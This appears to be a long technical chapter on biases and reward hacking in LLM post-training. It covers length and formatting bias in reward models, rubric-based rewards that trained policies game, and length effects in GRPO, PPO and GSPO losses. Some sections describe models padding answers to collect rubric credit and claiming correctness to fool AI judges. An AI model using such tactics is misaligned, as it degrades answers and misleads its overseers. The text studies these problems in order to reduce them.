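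Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that length played a much larger role. They used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a seven-billion-parameter model in three settings: general questions, technical questions, and conversation. On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

To see how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Improvement within the bins accounted for only 2% of the total gain for general questions, 27% for conversation, and 53% for technical questions, where the starting answers were already near the length limit.

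They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The policy trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on general questions, while the policy trained on the learned reward beat it in 58%. In conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%, respectively.

The language models that judged these comparisons may have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text in both settings, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more descriptive content. If so, rewarding length improved the answers somewhat, and the win rate isn't evidence that the learned reward did anything more.

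The comparison data leaned only slightly towards longer answers in all three settings, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. When the researchers balanced the general-question data by length, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Most of that reward model's advantage over guessing had therefore come from length.

Averaging several reward models doesn't remove a bias they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five models and found that this reduced reward hacking, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. But summaries still became too long when the reward measured quality and too short when it measured factual accuracy. Assistants also overused stock answer formats.

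### How little biased data it takes

Like length, formatting can raise an answer's score. In human votes that Zhang and colleagues collected from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winning answers and 32% of losing ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones. These differences alone don't prove bias, because better models may also format their answers more heavily.

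The pairs that differ in one feature give stronger evidence. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with emojis 87% of the time. FsfairX chose bold text 95.5% of the time but emojis 15% of the time, so one scorer's biases don't reliably predict another's.

Some of these biases were strong enough to reverse a judgement about content. In one example, GPT-4 ranked one solution to a trigonometry problem below another, then ranked it first after the researchers added bold text.

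To measure how much biased data produces such a preference, the team started with 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed responses containing the feature under test. They then added pairs in which the version with the feature always won. A reward model trained on the cleaned data chose lists 51% of the time. Adding about 100 list pairs, equal to 0.14% of the data, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

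A few hundred pairs had this much influence partly because nothing else in the data contradicted them. The cleaned data contained no lists, so the reward model learned about lists only from these pairs, and the list won in every one. In ordinary data, where lists sometimes lose, the same number of pairs would probably matter less. The result is most worrying for rare features, such as an unusual symbol or a catchphrase, which might appear in only a handful of comparisons.

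The bias carried over into the policies. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of its own answers ranked by a reward model. Bold text and lists became more common with every reward model they tried, including the one trained on cleaned data. They also used a biased reward model to compare training on a fixed set of answers with training on new answers, generated and scored as the policy changed. Training on new answers made the formatting habits stronger, producing about as much bias after 20,000 prompts as the fixed set did with 60,000.

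### Biases in recent reward models

Newer reward models can have the opposite length bias. In 2026, Fein and colleagues tested four reward models close to the best available and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each grade-school mathematics question, they used a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a longer rewrite of the correct answer of about 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

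| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they were similar in length, but it looked competent when the correct answer was longer. The four newer models did well on concise answers and worse on verbose ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this curation overcorrected.

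Part of the drop may be justified, because an eight-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose versions and could have added mistakes, which a good reward model should penalise. But a padded correct solution should still score higher than a wrong one, and the Allen Institute's reward model scored it higher only 56% of the time.

The researchers' correction works inside the reward model. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and calculates the score from it. The researchers average the hidden states of verbose answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. Before scoring a new response with hidden state h, they replace h with

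h − (p·h)p

which removes the part of the hidden state that lies along p. The method needs a few hundred examples and no retraining.

On the mathematics pairs, the correction recovered much of the lost accuracy for three of the newer models and had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B. It also returned the DeBERTa model's accuracy to chance, which confirms that its apparent skill came from length. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

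The benefit was smaller when the reward models chose among 64 answers. On new mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model. Accuracy with the other four changed by at most 0.2 points, but their scores had almost no correlation with length on these questions even before the correction. On open-ended prompts, where the researchers had to build a new direction from longer and shorter answers, the correction improved results for four models and worsened them for the Allen Institute's model.

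Fein and colleagues also found that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with its reward across 4,800 responses. Most correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text characteristic of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

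A policy trained on such a reward might drift towards Qwen's phrasing. However, the correlations don't control for quality, and Qwen2.5 is a stronger model than some others in the group, such as Llama 2. Text that resembles its output may be better on average. Testing pairs that express the same content in two models' styles would help separate style from quality.

### Voters as scorers

Public leaderboards have the same problem, with visitors in place of labellers. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes, giving one score to each language model instead of each response. In 2024, its operators introduced style control, which they described in *Does Style Matter?*. It adds terms for differences in style:

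P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' strengths. Each x is a difference between their answers in length or in the number of headings, bold passages or lists, and each b is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. The ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

Length had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjustment can also remove real quality. If a model's answers are longer because they explain more, and voters prefer them for that reason, the formula may count some of that preference as an effect of length.

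In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 from these votes, which put it in second place. An experimental chat version that wrote long answers full of emojis had earned the score, and developers received a different version. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. When they added the publicly released version, it ranked about 32nd. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop doesn't measure how much the emojis helped. But it does show that a high score from voters is weak evidence about a model that hasn't had the same tuning.

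### Familiar text and the loss of variety

Annotators may also favour text that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this typicality bias and argues that it helps explain why models' answers often become less varied after post-training. The paper found that when annotators had rated two answers equally correct, they tended to rate the more predictable one as more helpful. The researchers measured predictability by the probability that a model without post-training assigned to the text.

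The formula for the best policy shows how this reduces variety. Suppose the reward model learns to add α log p₀(y) to the score, where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of response y. The best policy then becomes

q(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r(y)/β)

where r is the rest of the reward. Among equally good responses, training raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1, so common responses gain at the expense of rare ones. Suppose a model has two equally good jokes and tells one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.01, the exponent is 6, and the more common joke's share rises to 92%.

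To test whether a reward model favors typical responses, a designer can take equally good responses to a prompt and correlate their reward scores with their log-probabilities under the starting model. Creative prompts are the most useful because they have many good answers. A loss of variety after training doesn't prove that the reward model is biased, because GRPO can concentrate probability on one strategy even when several receive equal rewards.

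### When longer answers are better

One objection to all of these tests is that people often have good reasons to prefer longer or more structured answers. A numbered list makes a procedure easier to follow, and a longer explanation may include something the reader needs. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on length at all could therefore predict people's preferences less accurately.

Attempts to remove the effect of length support this objection. Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing correction to FsfairX and tested it on a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 50% to 80% when the better answer had the plainer style, but fell from 88% to 60% when it had the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy stayed at about 71%.

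A correlation between score and length is only a reason to investigate. The evidence of bias is stronger when a reward model gives a longer or more heavily formatted answer the higher score even though the additions contribute nothing, or even though the answer contains a mistake. Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which the reward model FsfairX scored two explanations of why leaves change colour. A short, correct explanation scored −3.047, while a long one that used bold text and invented an "autumn hormone" scored slightly higher, at −3.031.

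By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts only a 50.4% preference for the false answer, so the reward model rated the two almost equally. But a false claim should have lowered the score by far more than length and bold text could raise it. This pair doesn't show which feature offset the false claim, since the answers differ in several. Adding the bold text to the short answer, or removing it from the long one, would begin to separate their effects.

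The designer should run these comparisons separately for different kinds of request. The newer models in Fein's tests penalised verbose mathematics solutions, yet their scores rose with length across a general benchmark. A single length penalty would have worsened the bias against verbose mathematics solutions. A longer answer to "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" should earn little or no bonus. For "Explain how the Berlin Wall fell", the bonus should roughly match how often people choose the longer answer when both are accurate.

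## Scoring answers with rubrics and AI judges

A learned reward model outputs only a score, so designers have to find its biases about length and style by experiment. A rubric states the scoring criteria, so a careful reader can often predict which sentences will earn reward. Large training runs now use rubrics too. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose technical reports suggest that developers used rubric-like criteria.

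### How verdicts become a reward

To compute the weighted sum behind a rubric reward, an AI judge gives each criterion, with weight w, a verdict g of 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with positive weights describe what a response should do, and criteria with negative weights describe what it shouldn't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses the formula

R = (Σ₊ w g + Σ₋ |w| (1 − g)) / Σ |w|

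where Σ₊ runs over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and the sum at the bottom over all of them. The reward lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user writes, "My smoke alarm chirps once a minute. What should I do?", and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that the battery is probably low and needs replacing | 4 |
| Mentions that dust can make an alarm chirp | 2 |
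| Mentions that alarms need replacing after about ten years | 2 |
| Advises the user to contact an electrician if unsure | 2 |

The answer "Your battery is probably low, so replace it" scores 4/10, or 0.4, although most users need nothing more. Adding one sentence about dust, one about the alarm's age and one about electricians raises the score to 1. The sentence about electricians is a disclaimer that earns 0.2, even though nothing in the question suggests the user needs one.

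Adding five paragraphs on the history of smoke alarms would leave the score at 1, because no criterion penalizes irrelevant material. Adding topics can even raise an answer's score, because the policy answers without access to the rubric and each new topic might meet a criterion the answer would otherwise have missed.

Because the score is a sum, an answer can also make up for missing an essential point by collecting easy ones. An answer that mentions dust, age and electricians but never the battery scores 0.6, which is higher than the score of the short answer that solves the problem.

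All four criteria are presence-based, meaning that a response meets them by containing something. An absence-based criterion concerns something a response should not contain, such as a false statement or an invented detail. Presence-based criteria are easier to write, because a writer can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it could go wrong. Instructions for generating rubrics can add to the imbalance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which describes a widely used version of the method, prompts a language model for essential, important and optional criteria and for common pitfalls. The prompt suggests a criterion for conciseness only "if brevity is valued", and then only as optional.

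### When the judge gives credit by mistake

To separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the reward.

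Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of the cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited a claim that the response never stated or didn't support as the criterion required. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

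Responses can also earn high scores by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) found. The paper regraded such responses with instructions to ignore these claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. The same approach would catch many of the mistakes above, since a judge can't quote a claim that the response never makes. It wouldn't change the smoke-alarm scores, because every verdict there was already right.

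### Higher scores and worse answers

Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, training on medical questions made the answers do worse in comparisons without the rubric. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but they preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it.

The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubric. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. Part of this result reflects the judges' instructions, which were to rate conciseness among other qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. But almost anyone would count the drop in factual correctness as a fault.

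The rubrics help explain the split. Across 500 prompts, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria that required a safety disclaimer. The trained model met 60.4% of these, up from 25.6%, yet the judges without the rubric rated its answers slightly less safe than before training.

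The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it grew from 2,067 to 3,444. For a given prompt, later versions of the model that met more presence-based criteria also tended to write longer answers (a correlation of 0.53), but absence-based criteria showed no such link. Longer answers also contained more false claims, largely because they contained more claims overall.

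*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cautions that these links are correlational. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. The researchers also ran each configuration only once and didn't test the effect of changing the balance of criteria.

### Length as a symptom

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides those missing experiments. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from the same collection and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

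| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, one appropriateness criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
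| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, one appropriateness criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

With the ordinary weighted sum, coverage rose by about five points while appropriateness fell by more than half. One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation.

Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness. Length may still have contributed to the problem, because even the shorter answers were more than twice as long as the starting model's. The model trained with ProRubric, the researchers' alternative, provides stronger evidence that length isn't the only cause. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters but scored about ten points higher than the 6,800-character answers. The two sets of answers differ in what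 the reward encouraged the model to add.

ProRubric sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding what the patient should do next. A language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition for failing the answer, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the answer earns that group's weight only if it satisfies everything in the group.

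Much of the benefit came from grouping the criteria. When the researchers kept the original wording but required all the criteria in a group to hold, they recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Asking the judge for one overall score on the unchanged list recovered slightly more. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training data weren't the problem.

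The earlier study attributes the problem to penalties missing from the rubric, while the later one attributes it to summing the criteria. The results in the table support both explanations. Adding one appropriateness criterion to the ordinary sum gained about eight points, grouping the original criteria gained about nine, and combining the added criterion with ProRubric gained 17. Even that version stayed 11 points below the starting model, partly because scores are still added across groups and extra material can still earn reward.

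The measured loss also depends on which model is the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores in the table, agrees with physicians almost as often as physicians agree with one another. Its scores fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while scores from another judge, in the same family as the training judge, fell from 78.0 to 69.8.

### Where the result weakens

The case against the weighted sum is weaker for science questions. For these, the researchers scored appropriateness on four general criteria, including whether an answer avoids unnecessary material. The appropriateness score fell by 11.2 points, but changing only how the original criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2 of those points. ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5, so the rewriting mattered as well as the grouping.

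Science rubrics also gave less reward for superficial additions. A typical criterion required a derivation, such as calculating a threshold energy, so a response couldn't meet it just by naming a concept. When the researchers added the name of a rubric item to 300 science answers without explaining it, the reward stayed the same in 195 cases. Adding correct but unrequested material still raised the reward by 10.8 points out of 100.

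Two AI judges that weren't given the rubric disagreed about whether training had made the science answers worse. Among comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model 1% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 90% of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges weighed those qualities differently. A student reviewing a topic might prefer the trained model's answers, while someone with a specific question might prefer the starting model's.

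On writing tasks, ordinary rubric training improved appropriateness by 16 points, and both judges preferred the trained model. The study can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric, because science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while those in the other three domains averaged 27 to 32, all with positive weights.

### Choices for a rubric writer

Before training, a rubric writer can edit the starting model's answers and measure how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this for 300 medical cases. Naming a rubric item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so neither of those serious faults had much more effect than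 a change in wording.

Some of this depends on how the rubric is worded. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells rubric writers to ask how the parts of an answer support one another, rather than just list things to mention. In the smoke-alarm rubric, "explains how to tell whether dust is the cause" would be harder to satisfy with a passing remark than "mentions dust". Such criteria are also harder to judge, so the judge may make more mistakes.

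Changing the weights is easier but may do little. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates the weight of each criterion from the method that combines the criteria. In the medical experiments, tripling the weights of critical criteria and removing those of formatting and duplicate criteria left appropriateness at 25.3, because the model could still make up for missing an essential criterion by scoring well on others.

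An absence criterion penalizes padding. Suppose we add "Repeats itself or includes material unrelated to the chirping" to the smoke-alarm rubric, with a weight of −3. A complete, focused answer still scores 1, while the same answer with five paragraphs of history scores 10/13, or 0.77. But a focused answer that leaves out the battery scores 0.69, which is still higher than the 0.54 for the short answer that mentions the battery.

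The judge also has to apply such a criterion well. The added criterion in the medical study required answers to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The training judge failed 54% of the starting model's answers on it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about half of a sample of those failures unwarranted. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 82%, while deleting their key sentence raised it only to 57%, so in practice the criterion worked much like a length penalty.

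A more thorough version, described in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), adds to the usual credit for coverage a reward for each part of a response that is both necessary and factually correct. Compared with rewarding coverage alone, this shortened the answers and raised their win rate against the starting model from 10.6% to 68.0% on one medical dataset and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. The method requires checking facts as well as judging what the question needs.

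Grouping addresses the missing battery. In an ordinary sum, meeting criterion i adds w_i/W to the reward, where W is the total weight, whatever else the response contains. In a group with weight w_G, if the response meets each criterion independently, the expected gain is

(w_G/W) × Π p_j

where Π p_j is the product of the probabilities of meeting the group's other criteria. Suppose the rubric groups the criteria on the battery, dust and age, with a combined weight of 8. A sentence about dust now earns nothing if the battery advice is missing and 0.8 if the other two are present.

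This grouping also gives the short, useful answer a score of 0, so a group should contain only criteria that every good answer must meet. Large groups can also weaken training. When the researchers put all the medical criteria into one group, every response in about two thirds of the sets received the same reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to compare. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces such ties by replacing each yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". Grouping can also reduce breadth. On a benchmark of research questions that rewarded exhaustive coverage, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the ordinary sum 62.9.

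In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall is a failure serious enough to remove the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria. A model can't recover the points by adding more content, but a single false alarm from the judge can remove the reward for a good response.

A second judge that doesn't see the rubric can catch faults the rubric omits. This judge should come from a different model family and compare anonymous answers in both orders. Its scores should not be part of the reward, because training would then exploit its mistakes too. Running it at every checkpoint adds expense, and the science results show that its verdict may depend on how heavily it weights completeness. When judges disagree for this reason, a sample of human judgments can help resolve the disagreement.

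*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a less compute-intensive signal for when to stop training. It compares the probability the policy assigns to an answer with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference closely tracked the rubric scores from the three stronger models, so it can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out.

The second judge's first comparison should come early in training. When ProRubric repeated the medical training with the ordinary sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

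## Rewarding correct answers: longer reasoning, mixed languages and format gaming

Unlike a rubric, which scores what a response contains, a verifiable reward usually scores only the final answer. Training still changes the length and languages of the reasoning before that answer, even though the reward doesn't depend on either.

Response length is the best-known case. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. R1-Zero's responses kept getting longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign that it was learning to check and correct its own work. Longer reasoning may well have helped it find correct answers, but the formula that turns rewards into model updates can also change response length, even when the reward doesn't depend on length.

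### The GRPO loss and its division by length

For each prompt, GRPO samples G responses. Let Lᵢ be the number of tokens in response i and Aᵢ its advantage. Leaving out the optional KL penalty, training maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

The loss is the negative of this quantity. The inner sum runs over the tokens of a response. For each token, ρ is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, so ρ starts at 1. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range around 1, and a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen far enough if its advantage is positive, or fallen far enough if its advantage is negative.

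Every token in a response has the same advantage, which is divided by the response's length, Lᵢ. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. The update pushes down each token of a 500-token answer by 0.002, but each token of a 2,000-token answer by only 0.0005. If both answers are right and have an advantage of +1, the update pushes up the shorter one's tokens four times as hard. The division therefore favours short right answers and long wrong ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this bias accounts for part of the growth in response length that people had interpreted as better reasoning.

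The division doesn't necessarily raise the average length, though. Suppose a model gives four equally likely responses to a prompt, and assume again that a small update changes each response's probability in proportion to its weight in the loss. The table shows one such update.

| Response | Push per token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 500 tokens | +0.002 | 25% | 30% |
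| Right, 2,000 tokens | +0.0005 | 25% | 26.25% |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.002 | 25% | 20% |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.0005 | 25% | 23.75% |

The average right answer shrinks from 1,250 tokens to 1,200, and the average wrong answer grows to about 1,314. These changes cancel out, so the overall average stays at 1,250.

The covariance from the Price equation shows when they cancel. With the division, the pressure on length is proportional to

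Cov(A/L, L) = E[A] − E[A/L] E[L] = −E[A/L] E[L]

since advantages average zero within a group. If right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, E[A/L] is zero too and nothing pushes the average up or down. A real model shares its weights across responses and prompts, so its updates won't follow this calculation exactly. But the calculation gives a reason to track right and wrong answers separately, since a flat average can hide opposite changes in the two.

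### Taking the division out

The division isn't part of the objective that reinforcement learning starts from. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the update from the expected reward. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient is

E[R Σₜ ∇ log π(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)]

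where R is the reward and π is the policy. A longer response contributes more terms, and nothing divides them by their number.

Liu and colleagues' corrected loss, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), goes back to this form by replacing Lᵢ with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens per response. If the constant is 3,000 and a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, the update pushes down each of its tokens by about 0.00033, however long the answer is. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

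The researchers compared the two losses on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model. They trained it on competition mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both losses while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO and was about as accurate.

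This is good evidence that the late growth was mostly waste. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The early growth happened under both losses, so it needs another explanation.

Liu and colleagues found the same bias in code for PPO, the older algorithm. All five popular open-source implementations they checked divide the loss by response length, although the PPO objective doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Designers therefore need to check the code as well as the algorithm's name to know which loss a training run uses.

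DAPO, another 2025 variant of GRPO, handles length differently. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, describe its loss as dividing by the total number of tokens in the group:

J = (1/Σᵢ Lᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

The four responses in the table contain 5,000 tokens, so every token in any response would get a push of 0.0002 up or down. This removes the bias within a group. Tokens from different prompts can still get different weights, because in a group with 20,000 tokens each token gets a push of only 0.00005.

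### PPO and problems the model can't solve

PPO can lengthen responses in a way that GRPO can't, because it still updates the model when every attempt fails. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate the expected reward from each point in a response. A setting called lambda then controls how much credit earlier tokens get for the final result. At a common value of 0.95, each step back from the end multiplies the credit by 0.95, so a token 50 places from the end gets about 8% of the final signal.

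Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this does to length. Let R be the final reward minus the network's estimate just before the end, and ignore smaller errors in its earlier estimates. The credit given to all the tokens of a long response adds up to about

R(1 + λ + λ² + …) = R/(1 − λ)

which is 20R when lambda is 0.95. Averaging over T tokens gives 20R/T. If R is −0.5, the average is −0.02 for a 500-token response and −0.005 for a 2,000-token one, so a longer failure costs less. When R is positive, a shorter success earns more. The dependence on length again comes from averaging over tokens, since the total is 20R in either case.

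To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek R1, on four olympiad problems that it had never solved in extensive sampling. Every response earned a reward of −0.5. The responses grew longer during training, and the loss fell as they did. The model had no successful attempts to learn from, so the extra length can't have come from reasoning that worked.

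GRPO training on the same kind of problem instead shortened the responses to fewer than 80 tokens. Every score in a group was equal, so only the KL penalty still influenced training. It probably favored short responses because they depart less from the starting model in total. A group of all-wrong answers is therefore harmless in GRPO only if the KL penalty is off or other problems provide a training signal.

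Fatemi and colleagues also object to the explanation behind Dr. GRPO. They point out that a longer response has more tokens to add up as well as a larger number to divide by. The total push on a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is therefore −1 at any length. But without the division, the total push on a 2,000-token answer would be four times that on a 500-token one, so the division does change the result. Their own analysis also concludes that GRPO favours longer wrong answers and shorter right ones.

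### Why GSPO can shorten responses

The same division can make responses collapse in length. Group sequence policy optimisation, or GSPO, is a 2025 algorithm designed to stabilise training in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. It replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

sᵢ = [π(yᵢ) / π_old(yᵢ)]^(1/Lᵢ)

where yᵢ is the response, π the current policy and π_old the policy that wrote it. The exponent brings the division back, because the gradient of sᵢ contains a factor of 1/Lᵢ.

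Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the bias matters little in GRPO, where right and wrong answers have roughly equal influence on the update, and much more in GSPO. When GSPO clips a response, it drops all of its tokens. Developers often let sᵢ rise further above 1 than fall below it, so GSPO drops more wrong answers than right ones. The right answers then dominate the update, and among them, dividing by length favours short ones.

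In the earlier example, if clipping removes both wrong answers from the update in the table, the update from the two right answers lowers the average length from 1,250 tokens to about 1,222 in a single step. Without the division, the two right answers would gain equally and the average wouldn't change.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images as well as text, with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping everything else the same. Responses grew longer under GRPO, but their length collapsed under GSPO. When the researchers added a set of harder mathematics problems to the training data, responses grew longer even under GSPO. Response length didn't collapse in the study's two text-only models either, but their responses were much shorter under GSPO than under a corrected loss that multiplies each response's term by its length.

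That correction lengthened responses and Dr. GRPO shortened them, although both remove a division by length. A designer therefore shouldn't expect an unbiased loss to make responses shorter, only to make their length depend more on which ones earn reward.

### How much of the extra length is useful

If longer attempts succeed more often, a reward for correctness will make responses longer under any of these losses. Working through a second method or checking arithmetic takes more tokens.

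Results from the corrected version of GSPO support this explanation. On validation problems, it raised the average response length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from 11.8% to 14.7% for the smaller model and from 76.7% to 83.6% for the larger one. Changing the loss also changed how much each response counted in training, so the accuracy gains may not all come from longer responses.

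Other evidence suggests that models often write far more than they need. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to further train two models distilled from R1 on just eight mathematics problems that the models could sometimes solve. The reward had no term for length. Across four benchmarks, the smaller model's average response fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119 and the larger model's from 5,249 to 3,149.

Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of gains on a multiple-choice science benchmark. Both models lost between one and three percentage points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks, although the researchers say that accuracy held steady or improved. The researchers had also picked checkpoints that gave short responses with reasonable accuracy. Cutting the reasoning roughly in half therefore probably did some harm to accuracy, though not much.

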